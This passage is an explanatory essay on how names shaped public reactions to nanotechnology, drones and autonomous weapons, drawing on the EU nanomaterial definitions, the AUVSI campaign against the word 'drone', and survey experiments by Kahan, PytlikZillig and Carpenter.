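Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. An earlier version had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final law replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already used, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. The National Research Council panel that carried out the review also looked at Drexler's proposals, and concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would achieve.

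According to The New Atlantis (2004), an American journal of technology and society, politicians who spoke of nanotechnology's industrial promise had Drexler's vision in mind rather than products such as stain-free trousers. If so, materials scientists benefited from expectations Drexler had raised, while the definition let the programme spend nothing on assemblers. But the definition didn't forbid such work. Expert reviewers, many of whom shared Smalley's doubts, could have rejected proposals for it under any name, so it's hard to say how much money the wording itself cost Drexler.

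Drexler kept changing his vocabulary. In 2004 he said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". That year he and Chris Phoenix also argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. By his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, he was using the term "atomically precise manufacturing", which drops "nano" and describes the product's accuracy. The US Department of Energy later ran a small research programme under that name, with far more modest aims than a desktop factory.

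### The campaign for a moratorium and the "Magic Nano" recall

The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified seeds, called for a moratorium in 2003. It tried to replace "nanotechnology" with "atomtechnology", which didn't catch on. British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later denied using the expression. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for advice.

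The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering used the plural "nanotechnologies" in their 2004 report because they considered the materials and uses too varied to judge together. They thought self-replicating machines were too remote a prospect to need regulation, and they rejected a moratorium. They were more concerned about manufactured particles that people might inhale or that might escape into soil and water, since a substance that is safe in larger pieces may not be safe as a fine powder. They recommended that regulators treat such particles as new chemicals and that ingredient lists identify them.

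In late March 2006 an accident seemed to confirm the campaigners' fears. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, BfR, recorded 97 incidents in four days after people used two "nano" sealing sprays from the company Kleinmann, the better known of which was a bathroom and glass sealant called "Magic Nano". Some people had severe breathing trouble, and a few had fluid on the lungs. On 6 April, ETC Group cited the case in *Nanotech Product Recall Underscores Need for Nanotech Moratorium* (2006) to renew the demand for a halt to laboratory research and a recall of consumer products containing engineered nanoparticles.

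The experts BfR consulted that spring couldn't yet tell whether nanoparticles had played a part. On 14 April, *Magic Nano shows industry need for standard terminology* (von Bubnoff, 2006) reported that, according to a scientist at the firm that made the liquid, it contained no nanoparticles and was named for the water-repellent film, about 100 nanometres thick, that it left on a surface. In late May the manufacturers also told BfR that there were no nanoparticles, and two specialist laboratories confirmed it, according to *Nano particles were not the cause of health problems*. Investigators still hadn't fully worked out which other ingredient had caused the symptoms.

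The name "Magic Nano" may have been accurate. A film 100 nanometres thick fits a definition based on scale and would have counted as nanotechnology under the American programme. But the campaigners and the Royal Society were worried about loose particles. Shoppers who read "nano" on the can could not tell whether it meant a thin film or loose particles, and for about two months the authorities could not tell either.

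### The same information, opposite reactions

Many advocates of nanotechnology expected people to like it more as they learned more about it, because surveys showed that those who knew about it liked it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues doubted this. They study "cultural cognition", the tendency to believe whatever factual claims about risk fit one's values. People who admire commerce may resist evidence that industry is dangerous, since such evidence would justify restrictions, while people who blame commerce for inequality may accept it readily.

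*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 online survey of 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments, and one on possible risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then rated whether the benefits or the risks would be greater, from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

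A separate questionnaire placed each person on two scales of values. One runs from individualists, who want markets and people left alone, to communitarians, who put more weight on collective needs. The other runs from hierarchs, who are comfortable with differences of rank, to egalitarians, who are not. The groups in the table overlap because everyone has a place on both scales.

| Group | Description only | With benefits and risks | Change |
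|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The average barely moved because opposite reactions cancelled out. Among people who read only the description, communitarians were slightly more favourable than individualists, but among those who read the two paragraphs, individualists were clearly more favourable. The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size, since the total swing between the two groups was a modest 0.27 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach, and the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

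*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), the journal version of the study, found little evidence for the "familiarity hypothesis", the hope that support would grow with knowledge. Of the people who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81 percent thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the people who knew more were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which reading about nanotechnology can hardly explain. People who are relaxed about risk in general were probably more likely to have taken an interest in nanotechnology.

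The experiment varied the information people received, not the name, so it doesn't measure the effect of the name. It does show how little people needed to know to form an opinion. Over 80 percent of those who read only the description had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before, yet 89 percent gave an opinion. The best predictor of that opinion was whether nanotechnology made them feel good or bad. That may explain less than it seems to, since someone who says it makes them feel bad has already partly answered the question about risk.

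Further experiments from the same group suggest that sponsors can't easily choose a frame that pleases everyone. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that stressing consumer goods led individualists to see more benefit but egalitarians and communitarians to see more risk. Stressing pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. When people were told that nanotechnology could remove arsenic from groundwater or protect against biological weapons, they became more worried about nanotechnology, apparently because fear of arsenic, for example, carried over to the technology meant to remove it.

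### A nano label on sunscreen

Michael Siegrist and Carmen Keller (2011) tested labels more directly in *Labeling of Nanotechnology Consumer Products Can Influence Risk and Benefit Perceptions*. They posted questionnaires to households in German-speaking Switzerland and received 1,382 replies. Each questionnaire showed a picture of an invented brand of sunscreen. One group saw an ordinary bottle, another saw the same bottle labelled as containing synthetic nanoparticles, and four more saw the labelled bottle with added text.

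On a six-point scale, people rated the health risk of regular use at 2.76 without the label and 3.27 with it. The published figures give this 0.51-point increase a 95 percent margin of about 0.25 points either way, so the label almost certainly raised perceived risk. Perceived benefit fell from 4.09 to 3.89, a drop small enough to be chance. Reassuring information did little to lower perceived risk. A group that also read that healthy skin keeps such particles out rated the risk at 3.32, and a group that read about longer-lasting protection and a lower risk of skin cancer still rated it at 3.10.

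Vermont's GM labels caused no such alarm, but Vermonters were judging GM food in general after months of seeing labels on familiar groceries, while the Swiss judged one unknown product from one picture. The Swiss label also gave people new information in words many found unfamiliar. Siegrist and Keller acknowledge that "synthetic" may have caused some of the alarm. A label naming another obscure ingredient would have helped show whether "nano" alarmed people more than other technical terms would.

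### How European law counts particles

The European Union's 2009 cosmetics regulation, which took full effect in 2013, requires manufacturers to write "(nano)" after the name of any ingredient in the form of a nanomaterial, as in "Titanium Dioxide (nano)". Its own definition of a nanomaterial covers only materials that manufacturers make deliberately at the nanoscale and that don't dissolve or break down in the body.

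Other laws needed a test for powders, in which particles vary in size. In 2011 the European Commission recommended counting a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measured between 1 and 100 nanometres. Its scientific advisers had suggested a threshold of 0.15 percent. The Commission acknowledged that there was no clear scientific basis for any particular figure, and chose a higher one because 0.15 percent would have covered so many materials.

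The test is based on the number of particles, not their weight. Suppose a powder has 60 round particles 50 nanometres across for every 40 that are 200 nanometres across. It is a nanomaterial because 60 percent of its particles are small enough. But a particle four times as wide has 64 times the volume, so the small particles make up only about 2 percent of the weight. If the proportions are reversed, with 40 small particles for every 60 large ones, the powder is no longer a nanomaterial, although its small particles are the same size. Both powders would have qualified under a threshold of 0.15 percent.

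Whether titanium dioxide meets the 2011 definition depends on its grade. In the grades used in sunscreen to block ultraviolet light, nearly all the particles are small enough to qualify as nanoparticles. In E171, the grade that used to whiten sweets and chewing gum, usually fewer than half are, so it tends to fall outside the definition even though it contains many nanoparticles. The EU banned E171 from food in 2022 because its food safety agency could no longer rule out damage to DNA, and the ban applies regardless of particle size. Carbon black generally meets the definition, although nobody thought of it as nanotechnology when the tyre industry began using it to strengthen car tyres about a century ago.

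The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) kept the threshold at half after years of review. The new text covers only solid particles, and a nanomaterial now "consists of" particles where it used to "contain" them. According to an accompanying staff paper from the European Commission (2022), this makes clear that the term refers to the particulate material itself. A sunscreen that contains a nanomaterial is therefore not itself a nanomaterial. The French health and safety agency ANSES objected that the revision left out too many nanoscale objects and could weaken protection. REACH, the main EU chemicals law, still used the 2011 version in 2025, according to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service.

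The EU has loosened its separate rules on notification. Companies had to notify the Commission six months before selling a cosmetic that contained nanomaterials. A deal in June 2026 kept the notification requirement but removed the six-month wait, according to the consultancy CIRS Group. EU ministers approved the regulation in November, The Brussels Times reported in *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026).

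### Why the revolt did not come

Kahan and Rejeski warned in 2009 that nanotechnology was poised to cause bitter political conflict, as nuclear power and GM crops had, though they thought better communication could prevent it. No such conflict followed, even though nanotechnology had a hostile name. "Grey goo" was as vivid as "Frankenfood", and a bestselling novel and Prince Charles's concerns helped publicise it. But the name described a danger from machines that didn't exist, so consumers had no product to refuse.

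Lack of attention is a better explanation, and Kahan's own results support it. People with different values hardly differed in their views of nanotechnology until they read about its benefits and risks, so a public that seldom came across these arguments would have had little to disagree about. This doesn't explain why the arguments stayed obscure. Early public consultation, which British officials hoped would prevent a repeat of the GM dispute, probably isn't the main reason. The United States did less to consult the public on risks before products reached shops, and had no revolt either.

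The products probably mattered more. Consumers met nanotechnology in tennis rackets and sunscreen, where they could see some advantage, whereas GM soya offered shoppers no benefit they could notice. A survey by researchers in Texas and London found that Americans rated nanotechnology as less risky than herbicides or food preservatives, and would use particular products despite health risks if the benefits were high (summarised in Technology Law Source, 2006). Nanotechnology was also hard to boycott, because the word covers tyres, computer chips and bathroom sprays, and campaigners had no single product or dominant company to target. The same breadth could have let one accident discredit every product called "nano", but "Magic Nano" did no such lasting damage. Shops withdrew the sprays within days, and within two months they were found to contain no nanoparticles.

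Food companies also avoided the word. Nanowerk (2007), a nanotechnology news site, searched the websites of Kraft, Nestlé, Heinz and Altria for "nano" and found nothing, although almost all the large food companies were doing research in the field. At the time, Apple was selling a music player called the iPod Nano, so the word can't have repelled everyone. If shoppers didn't know which foods involved nanotechnology, the lack of protest doesn't show that they accepted it. European sunscreen is a slightly better test, because the ingredient has been marked "(nano)" since 2013 without provoking a boycott. But a word in brackets in a long list of chemical names is far easier to miss than the label on Siegrist and Keller's bottle.

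## Drones and the industry's attempt to retire the word

Makers of small pilotless aircraft found it harder to avoid the word "drone" than food companies did to keep "nano" off their packaging. Few shoppers were looking for "nano", but the public already knew "drone", mostly from reports of missile strikes, by the time manufacturers wanted to sell the aircraft to farmers, film crews and police departments. In 2013 and 2014 the drone industry's main trade association tried to persuade American legislators and journalists to stop using the word.

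### From target practice to the armed Predator

In 1935 the Royal Navy showed visiting American naval officers the Queen Bee, a radio-controlled aircraft used as a target for anti-aircraft gunners. According to Jahara Matisek, an American military pilot and political scientist, the visitors began saying "drone", the word for a male bee, in reference to the British name. For decades afterwards, drones were mainly used as targets. The United States also flew drones with cameras over Vietnam, but few people outside the armed forces had reason to use the word.

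That changed after 2001, when a Predator with a Hellfire missile became the first armed unmanned aircraft to kill a target, as Wild, Murray and colleagues (2019) recount in *Public Perception of Drones… or Should that be Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems?* Over the next decade the CIA and the US military carried out hundreds of such strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere, and "drone strike" became a standard phrase in the news. Meanwhile, hobbyists and businesses began buying small helicopters with cameras for a few hundred dollars, and people called those drones too.

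### What each name implies about the pilot

The alternatives to "drone" differ in what they suggest about the human operator. The sheriff's office in Mesa County, Colorado, for example, used a two-pound, battery-powered helicopter to find hot spots in a burning church. "Unmanned aerial vehicle" (UAV) refers only to the helicopter and conveys only that nobody is on board. "Unmanned aircraft system" (UAS) also covers the ground controls, the radio link and, in the US Defense Department's definition, the people operating it. According to Matisek, the department switched from UAV to UAS in 2005 to match the Federal Aviation Administration.

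The US Air Force prefers "remotely piloted aircraft", which includes the pilot in the name. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation standards, uses a version of this term. "Uncrewed aircraft", a newer substitute for "unmanned aircraft", removes the reference to men but still describes the aircraft only by its lack of a crew.

The choice of term affects which machines it covers. The Defense Department defines an unmanned aircraft as one that can fly "with or without human remote control", so an aircraft that flies itself would qualify as unmanned but could hardly count as remotely piloted. A farmer's drone that follows a preset route over a field falls between self-flying and remotely piloted, because someone is responsible for the flight but nobody is steering.

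In 2014 General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior American military officer, rejected both "drone" and "unmanned aerial systems" in favor of "remotely piloted." He thought people imagined machines "making their own decisions" about strikes without human supervision. Matisek points out that every military drone then in use needed a person to operate it and release its weapons. (There is a separate dispute over what to call weapons that choose their own targets.) But "remotely piloted" addresses only the objection that nobody is in control, not objections to a strike because of who died in it.

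### The campaign of 2013 and 2014

Michael Toscano, president of the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), which had more than 7,500 members, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 20 March 2013 at a hearing titled *The Future of Drones in America* (2013). In his written testimony, *Opening Statement of Michael Toscano* (2013), he gave two reasons for avoiding "drone". He said the word left out the equipment on the ground and the human at the controls, and that it had a "hostile connotation" that didn't fit work such as assessing floods and fighting wildfires. He added that there was "nothing unmanned about an unmanned system". This was an awkward argument for his preferred term, because "unmanned" suggests that nobody is in control.

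The committee's chairman, Patrick Leahy, interrupted him later in the statement. Leahy thanked him for the advice about vocabulary and said, "We will decide what we will call them."

Journalists also resisted the change. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the Wi-Fi password in the media room at AUVSI's Washington convention that August was "DontSayDrones", and judged that the effort to change reporters' language had "failed miserably". Breaking Defense's *Don't Say Drones, Beg Drone Makers* (2013) objected to replacing a clear five-letter word with "eye-glazing acronyms". In Associations Now's *Don't Call It a Drone* (2013), Toscano explained that even well-informed people who heard "drone" pictured something military, hostile, armed, large and autonomous. AUVSI also wanted people to think of drone strikes simply as airstrikes, which crewed or uncrewed aircraft could carry out.

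The campaign had no single replacement for "drone". *The drone industry hates the word 'drone.' So, what's a better option?* (Clifford, 2014) reports that the army used "UAS" and the navy "UAV", while other suggestions included "remotely piloted aircraft" and "crone". A reporter who agreed to drop "drone" would still have had to choose among several terms that most readers didn't know.

That May, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had argued for the word "drone" in *"Drones" vs "UAVs"* (Stanley, 2013). He and a colleague had used "drones" in a 2011 report because readers would understand it at once. He suspected that the acronyms appealed mainly because they were bland, which separated the aircraft from the killings abroad. He also expected a "euphemism treadmill", in which a replacement word acquires the bad associations of the old one. He thought "UAV" would soon sound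 just as bad if drones went on killing civilians, and that "drone" would begin to sound better without any help from the industry if they brought real benefits.

Stanley's argument about clarity is stronger than his argument that a Predator and a $150 backyard model are the same tool in different hands. The Mesa County helicopter could fly for only 15 minutes, so it could not follow a suspect all day as a Predator could. The ACLU also had an interest in the word. Stanley admitted he didn't mind if "drone" reminded people of the technology's darker uses.

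In early 2014 the magazine Vice declared the naming contest over and told the industry to address people's worries about police surveillance. It cited a Rasmussen poll in which 60 percent of Americans opposed police use of drones. The criticism was partly unfair, since Toscano had spent more of his Senate testimony on safety rules and privacy than on the name. The poll also couldn't show that the word was harmless, because it didn't compare names. But Vice also reported a practical argument for keeping the word. Timothy Reuter, who founded a drone club in Washington, told a television journalist that if the club had called itself a remote control club, "you would not be here talking to me".

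### Four names in one experiment

Lisa PytlikZillig and three engineers at the University of Nebraska tested the industry's assumption in *A Drone by Any Other Name* (PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues, 2018). They surveyed 877 Americans, 576 in late 2014 and 301 a year later, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read a brief definition of the technology and then a short scenario in which either the government or a private company was exploring a use for it.

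The researchers randomly varied five things in the scenario. The aircraft were called "drones", "aerial robots", "unmanned aerial vehicles" or "unmanned aerial systems". Their purpose was economic (delivering packages), environmental (sampling water) or related to security (watching for crime). The user was public or private, and the aircraft were fully autonomous, partly autonomous or manually controlled. The researchers also presented the purpose either as promoting something good or as preventing something bad. For instance, water sampling might help discover clean sources or detect pollution.

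These choices make 144 possible scenarios, with only about six people for each. The researchers could still compare about 220 people per name because they assigned the other four features at random. Participants rated their approval and support on separate seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table gives the estimated effect of each change with the others held constant, along with margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

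| Change in the scenario | Effect on support (1–7) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| "Unmanned aerial system" instead of "drone" | −0.18 | ±0.29 |
| "Unmanned aerial vehicle" instead of "drone" | +0.04 | ±0.29 |
| "Aerial robot" instead of "drone" | +0.09 | ±0.29 |
| Fully instead of partly autonomous | −0.04 | ±0.25 |
| Manual instead of partly autonomous | −0.22 | ±0.25 |
| Promoting good instead of preventing harm | −0.23 | ±0.21 |
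| Company instead of government | −0.26 | ±0.21 |
| Economic instead of environmental purpose | −0.58 | ±0.25 |
| Security instead of environmental purpose | −1.36 | ±0.26 |

No name produced a difference larger than its margin of error. The data are compatible with a small benefit from saying "unmanned aerial vehicle", but not one much above a third of a point. Changing the purpose from security to the environment raised support by about four times that amount. Purpose accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in people's answers.

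Trust in the user was the other strong predictor. When PytlikZillig and colleagues added people's political attitudes and their views of the user's trustworthiness and competence, the share of variation explained rose from 13 to 40 percent. But the researchers assigned the purpose at random and could not do the same with trust. Participants rated the user after reading about the project, so some may have trusted the user because they liked the project. One of the trust questions asked whether the user would serve "values important to you". The experiment is therefore better evidence for the effect of purpose than of trust.

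The result for autonomy also counts against the industry's theory. Toscano and Dempsey both worried that people imagined drones flying without human control. Participants who read that computers controlled the aircraft entirely were no less supportive, even when the purpose was security. But the security scenarios involved looking for crime, so they don't show how people would react to an autonomous aircraft with missiles.

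The names did differ greatly in familiarity. Before reading the definition, 92 percent of the people asked about drones had heard of them, compared with 59 percent for unmanned aerial vehicles, 37 percent for unmanned aerial systems (UAS) and 33 percent for aerial robots. PytlikZillig and colleagues suggest that people translate the unfamiliar terms into "drone". The definition would have made the translation easier for participants than it is for someone reading "UAS" in a headline.

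### Two Australian studies

In an earlier Australian study, *Risk perception and the public acceptance of drones*, Clothier, Greer and colleagues (2015) surveyed the public twice and also found that terminology had a minimal effect on how risky or acceptable people considered the technology. Australians were fairly neutral about drones, probably because they knew little about them, and Clothier and colleagues expected media coverage to shape opinion later.

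The detailed results were mixed, according to Wild and colleagues. People judged "unmanned aircraft" the least risky but found their risks the least acceptable, which is hard to explain as a consistent response to the name. With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two names is up to 14 percentage points for a yes-or-no question, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

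Wild and colleagues' own survey is the most favourable to the industry. They asked visitors to a university open day in Melbourne how positively they felt about seven terms and received 83 usable replies. "Remotely piloted aircraft systems" scored highest and "drones" lowest (p = 0.08 for the difference). This is weak evidence, partly because comparing the highest and lowest of seven scores makes a large chance difference more likely. The researchers also told participants that the survey was about remotely piloted aircraft, then presented the terms in the same order each time, with "drones" last. Because everyone saw all seven terms, the survey measured which name people liked best, and people who dislike a name may still support the aircraft.

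### What people worried about under each name

The Nebraska researchers repeated their experiment with four more samples between 2016 and 2019, three of them designed to represent the national population. In *Public Opinions of Unmanned Aerial Technologies in 2014 to 2019*, PytlikZillig, Walther and colleagues (2019) combined all the surveys, with more than 7,200 participants. In this larger sample, the name did affect support, but the effect favoured "drone". Support was 0.17 points lower for "unmanned aerial vehicle" and 0.16 points lower for "unmanned aerial system", each with a margin of error of about 0.1. The difference for "aerial robot" was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

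These effects are tiny. The name explained 0.2 percent of the variation in support, while purpose explained nearly 7 percent. Still, on these figures, the industry would have lost a little support if everyone had adopted its vocabulary. People also supported manually controlled aircraft slightly less than partly or fully autonomous ones, so emphasizing human control was unlikely to help either.

The name had a much larger effect on what came to mind. In the nationally representative 2016 sample, 2,089 people described their hopes and concerns in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. The table shows the share of people who mentioned each concern.

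| Concern | "Drone" | "UAV" | "UAS" | "Aerial robot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51.7% | 24.2% | 27.7% | 30.0% |
| Misuse | 31.3% | 18.2% | 24.7% | 17.1% |
| Reliability | 11.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Autonomy or the pilot | 5.9% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Hijacking | 2.0% | 6.6% | 7.2% | 4.4% |

People asked about UAVs were less than half as likely to mention privacy as people asked about drones, and almost three times as likely to mention reliability. With about 520 people per name, these differences are too large to be due to chance. Autonomy came up least often when the word was "drone", although Toscano had listed it among the things people pictured when they heard that word. "Unmanned" may itself have drawn attention to the missing pilot. Familiarity may also have mattered, since people who had followed the news about drones could recall stories about spying, while those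 who had never heard of a UAV had to work out from the term what might go wrong.

So a name can change the reasons people give while leaving overall support almost unchanged, an effect that an experiment measuring only support would have missed. The reasons matter for regulation because someone worried about privacy will want police to obtain warrants, while someone worried about reliability will want engineers to inspect the aircraft. If the industry's terms had caught on, they might have shifted public concern from surveillance to safety.

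### Did the early state laws respond to the word?

At the March 2013 hearing, senators asked mostly about cameras, warrants, and how low an aircraft could fly over a house. Leahy reported worries about privacy in Vermont "from the far right to the far left", and Amie Stepanovich of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said that more than 30 states had introduced bills on drone surveillance. Politicians were also concerned about missile strikes. Two weeks earlier, Senator Rand Paul had spoken for almost 13 hours, demanding to know whether the president could order a drone strike against an American on American soil. Leahy mentioned targeted killings at the start of the hearing but said that another hearing would deal with them.

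The laws show the same concern. In April 2013 Idaho and Florida both restricted warrantless police surveillance, with exceptions. Idaho's law covers "unmanned aircraft systems", the industry's term, and Florida's covers "drones". Florida's definition of a drone closely follows an older Defense Department definition of an unmanned aerial vehicle, including the phrase "a lethal or nonlethal payload". Persuading Florida's legislators to change the word but keep the definition would therefore not have helped manufacturers.

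Local incidents prompted other laws. PytlikZillig and colleagues (2018) trace a Texas law restricting aerial photography to a case in which an environmental activist used a drone to catch a meat-processing plant dumping blood into a river. Paparazzi flying cameras over celebrities' homes led to California's 2015 law, which extended an existing privacy rule to anyone who enters the airspace above private land to take pictures, so its text didn't have to name the aircraft.

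Strikes abroad, and the word "drone," which linked them to police helicopters, probably helped these bills get attention. Drones had been in the news for years, and half of the people asked about them in 2016 thought of privacy. But news about surveillance may have created that association, and there is no state for comparison where legislators debated the same issue under another name. The laws prohibit spying, which people had reasons to object to whatever they called the aircraft.

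The legal scholar Ryan Calo told the senators that privacy law had gaps well beyond drones, and advised caution about a national law on drones alone. The Supreme Court had already allowed police to look into private property from a helicopter at 400 feet without a warrant. A law covering only uncrewed aircraft would not change that. The strongest argument for treating drones differently is their cost. Mesa County had been paying nearly $10,000 a year to have its landfill surveyed by crewed aircraft, and its own small drone did the survey for $200. At such prices, police could watch far more people, and do so more often.

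### How "drone" became respectable

Companies and hobbyists did more to shape the reputation of the word "drone" than the campaign to retire it. In December 2013 Jeff Bezos presented Amazon's plans for drone delivery on American television. Vice reported that a Minnesota brewery got almost entirely favourable coverage for delivering beer by drone, even after the FAA stopped it. Shops sold small quadcopters as "drones", and customers used them to film weddings and holidays. Brendan Schulman, a lawyer who specialised in drones, told Vice that the public's idea of a drone would broaden as the benefits became clear, while the industry would keep its own terms for internal use.

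Officials also adopted the word. In 2016 the FAA announced a Drone Advisory Committee at AUVSI's own annual conference. The trade magazine Aerospace America, which had long avoided the word, accepted it the following year. Its editor argued that the word's military associations remained but no longer dominated, and that nobody needed to be told that a three-kilogram quadcopter was unmanned. The Australian Government's *Validating the benefits of increased drone uptake for Australia* uses "drone" in its title and keeps "uncrewed aircraft system" for its list of abbreviations. By 2024 even AUVSI was running a lobbying coalition called the Partnership for Drone Competitiveness.

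In the Nebraska surveys, overall support for the technology did not rise measurably between 2014 and 2019. Among people who read the word "drone", support rose by about a tenth of a point a year, but the difference between this trend and the trends for the other names could be due to chance.

In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing American Drone Dominance*, whose opening sentence refers to "unmanned aircraft systems (UAS), otherwise known as drones". That August the FAA used the official term in the title of its proposed rule on flights beyond the operator's sight. Schulman had largely expected this pattern, with the technical name in regulations and the familiar one in headlines.

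Stanley had expected "drone" to lose its menace if peaceful uses displaced killing and surveillance. Peaceful uses multiplied, but the killing continued, and the war in Ukraine made cheap armed drones a military priority. The 2025 order promotes both commercial drone deliveries and the supply of drones to the armed forces. In February 2026 the Pentagon began testing small attack drones from competing companies under its Drone Dominance Program. By then the government was promoting drones partly through the association with weapons that AUVSI had tried to escape.

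## "Killer robots" and the definition of an autonomous weapon

General Dempsey disliked the word "drone" because he thought it made people imagine machines deciding for themselves whom to attack. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a New York advocacy organisation, began campaigning against weapons that would do this, which it called "killer robots". Armed forces call them "autonomous weapon systems", and diplomats at the United Nations usually add "lethal". Governments also disagree about the definition, so a weapon that one counts as autonomous may fall outside another's definition.

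### A name for headlines

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots* asked who could be blamed for a machine's war crimes, and two years later a group of scientists formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The phrase "killer robots" reached a much wider audience in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. In April 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began on the steps of Parliament in London. It soon included more than 30 organisations and had the support of Jody Williams, who won a Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines.

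Landmine campaigners could show the public survivors who had lost legs. Opponents of autonomous weapons had no survivors to photograph because they wanted a ban before anyone was hurt, like the one governments agreed in 1995 on lasers designed to blind. The term "killer robots" still gave newspapers an image to use. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wrote on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that, judging from her conversations with campaigners, they had chosen the label mainly to interest the media.

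Critics thought the name "killer robots" would frighten people. In *Forbes*, Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch of using "scare tactics" to simplify complex legal and technical questions. One of Carpenter's readers worried instead that comic-book language would make a serious subject easy to dismiss. Governments with large weapons programmes objected to the stigma. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American officials argued that states should encourage the technology where it could make attacks more accurate, rather than stigmatise or ban it. The name also fits some existing weapons badly. Few people would call a warship's automatic anti-missile gun a killer robot, although warships have carried such guns since about 1980.

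Public opinion has an unusual legal role in this dispute. The Martens clause, from the Hague Conventions, says that where no specific rule exists, people in war are still protected by "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that many people were shocked by the idea of machines killing on their own, and that governments should take this into account. Surveys could therefore serve as evidence in a legal argument, so it mattered whether the term "killer robots" had shaped the responses.

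### Carpenter's wording experiment

Carpenter tested this in 2013 with questions in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which she describes in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*. Of all respondents, 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40 percent who strongly opposed them. Another 26 percent were at least somewhat in favour, and 18 percent were unsure. The campaign for a ban had the support of 53 percent. Opposition was strongest on the far left and the far right. People with military experience opposed the weapons more than the general public did, and active-duty troops opposed them most.

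Carpenter varied the wording of both questions. In the first, half the participants read about "weapons" in dry military language and the other half read about "lethal robots". In the second, half were asked about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". For both questions, the differences in the answers were small and within the margin of error. Carpenter concluded that the machines themselves frighten people, whatever they are called, and that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

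That conclusion is probably right about large effects. With 500 people per wording and answers near 55 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the name could still have changed the answers of a few percent of Americans. The second question also came after everyone had considered machines choosing their own targets, which left the name less room to change their answers. Films had also been showing people killer robots for decades, and one unsure respondent wrote that the idea sounded like "the terminator in real life". If both wordings already reminded people of the same film, an experiment couldn't detect what the campaign's wording added.

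Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Opponents most often wrote that machines can't match human judgment of a situation, and many mentioned accountability, empathy or the risk of error. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. The drone experiments showed that a name can change people's reasons while hardly changing their support. Comparing reasons between the two wordings would therefore have been a more sensitive test of "killer robots" than comparing support.

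The campaign's later polls also found opposition without using the phrase "killer robots". In 2018 Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", explaining that these would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 61 percent were opposed and 22 percent in favour. Opposition was 52 percent in the United States and 37 percent in India, where 50 percent were in favour. Human Rights Watch (2019), for which Ipsos ran the poll, presented the results as a sign that the public expected governments to act.

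### When the weapon protects troops

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that this opposition was firm. In a 2016 article, *Public Opinion and the Killer Robot Debate*, he asked a new sample of Americans a version of Carpenter's question. Among participants given no further context, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support was higher among participants who read that the weapons would protect American troops or would be more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition brought the weapons into conflict with the Martens clause.

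Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that he had asked leading questions. He had tested reactions to the weapons' possible advantages but not to civilian deaths, malfunctions or a greater likelihood of war, all of which her own respondents had raised. She also distinguished conscience from judgments of usefulness. More people will approve of torture if a survey tells them it works and a bomb is about to go off, but this doesn't show that they think torture is right.

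Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure conscience. Carpenter had already established that people opposed autonomous weapons, so he wanted to know whether favourable arguments would change their minds. Some of his participants also read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He criticised questions that gave no context. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their first answers may not reflect settled opinions, and pacifists will oppose these weapons because they oppose all weapons.

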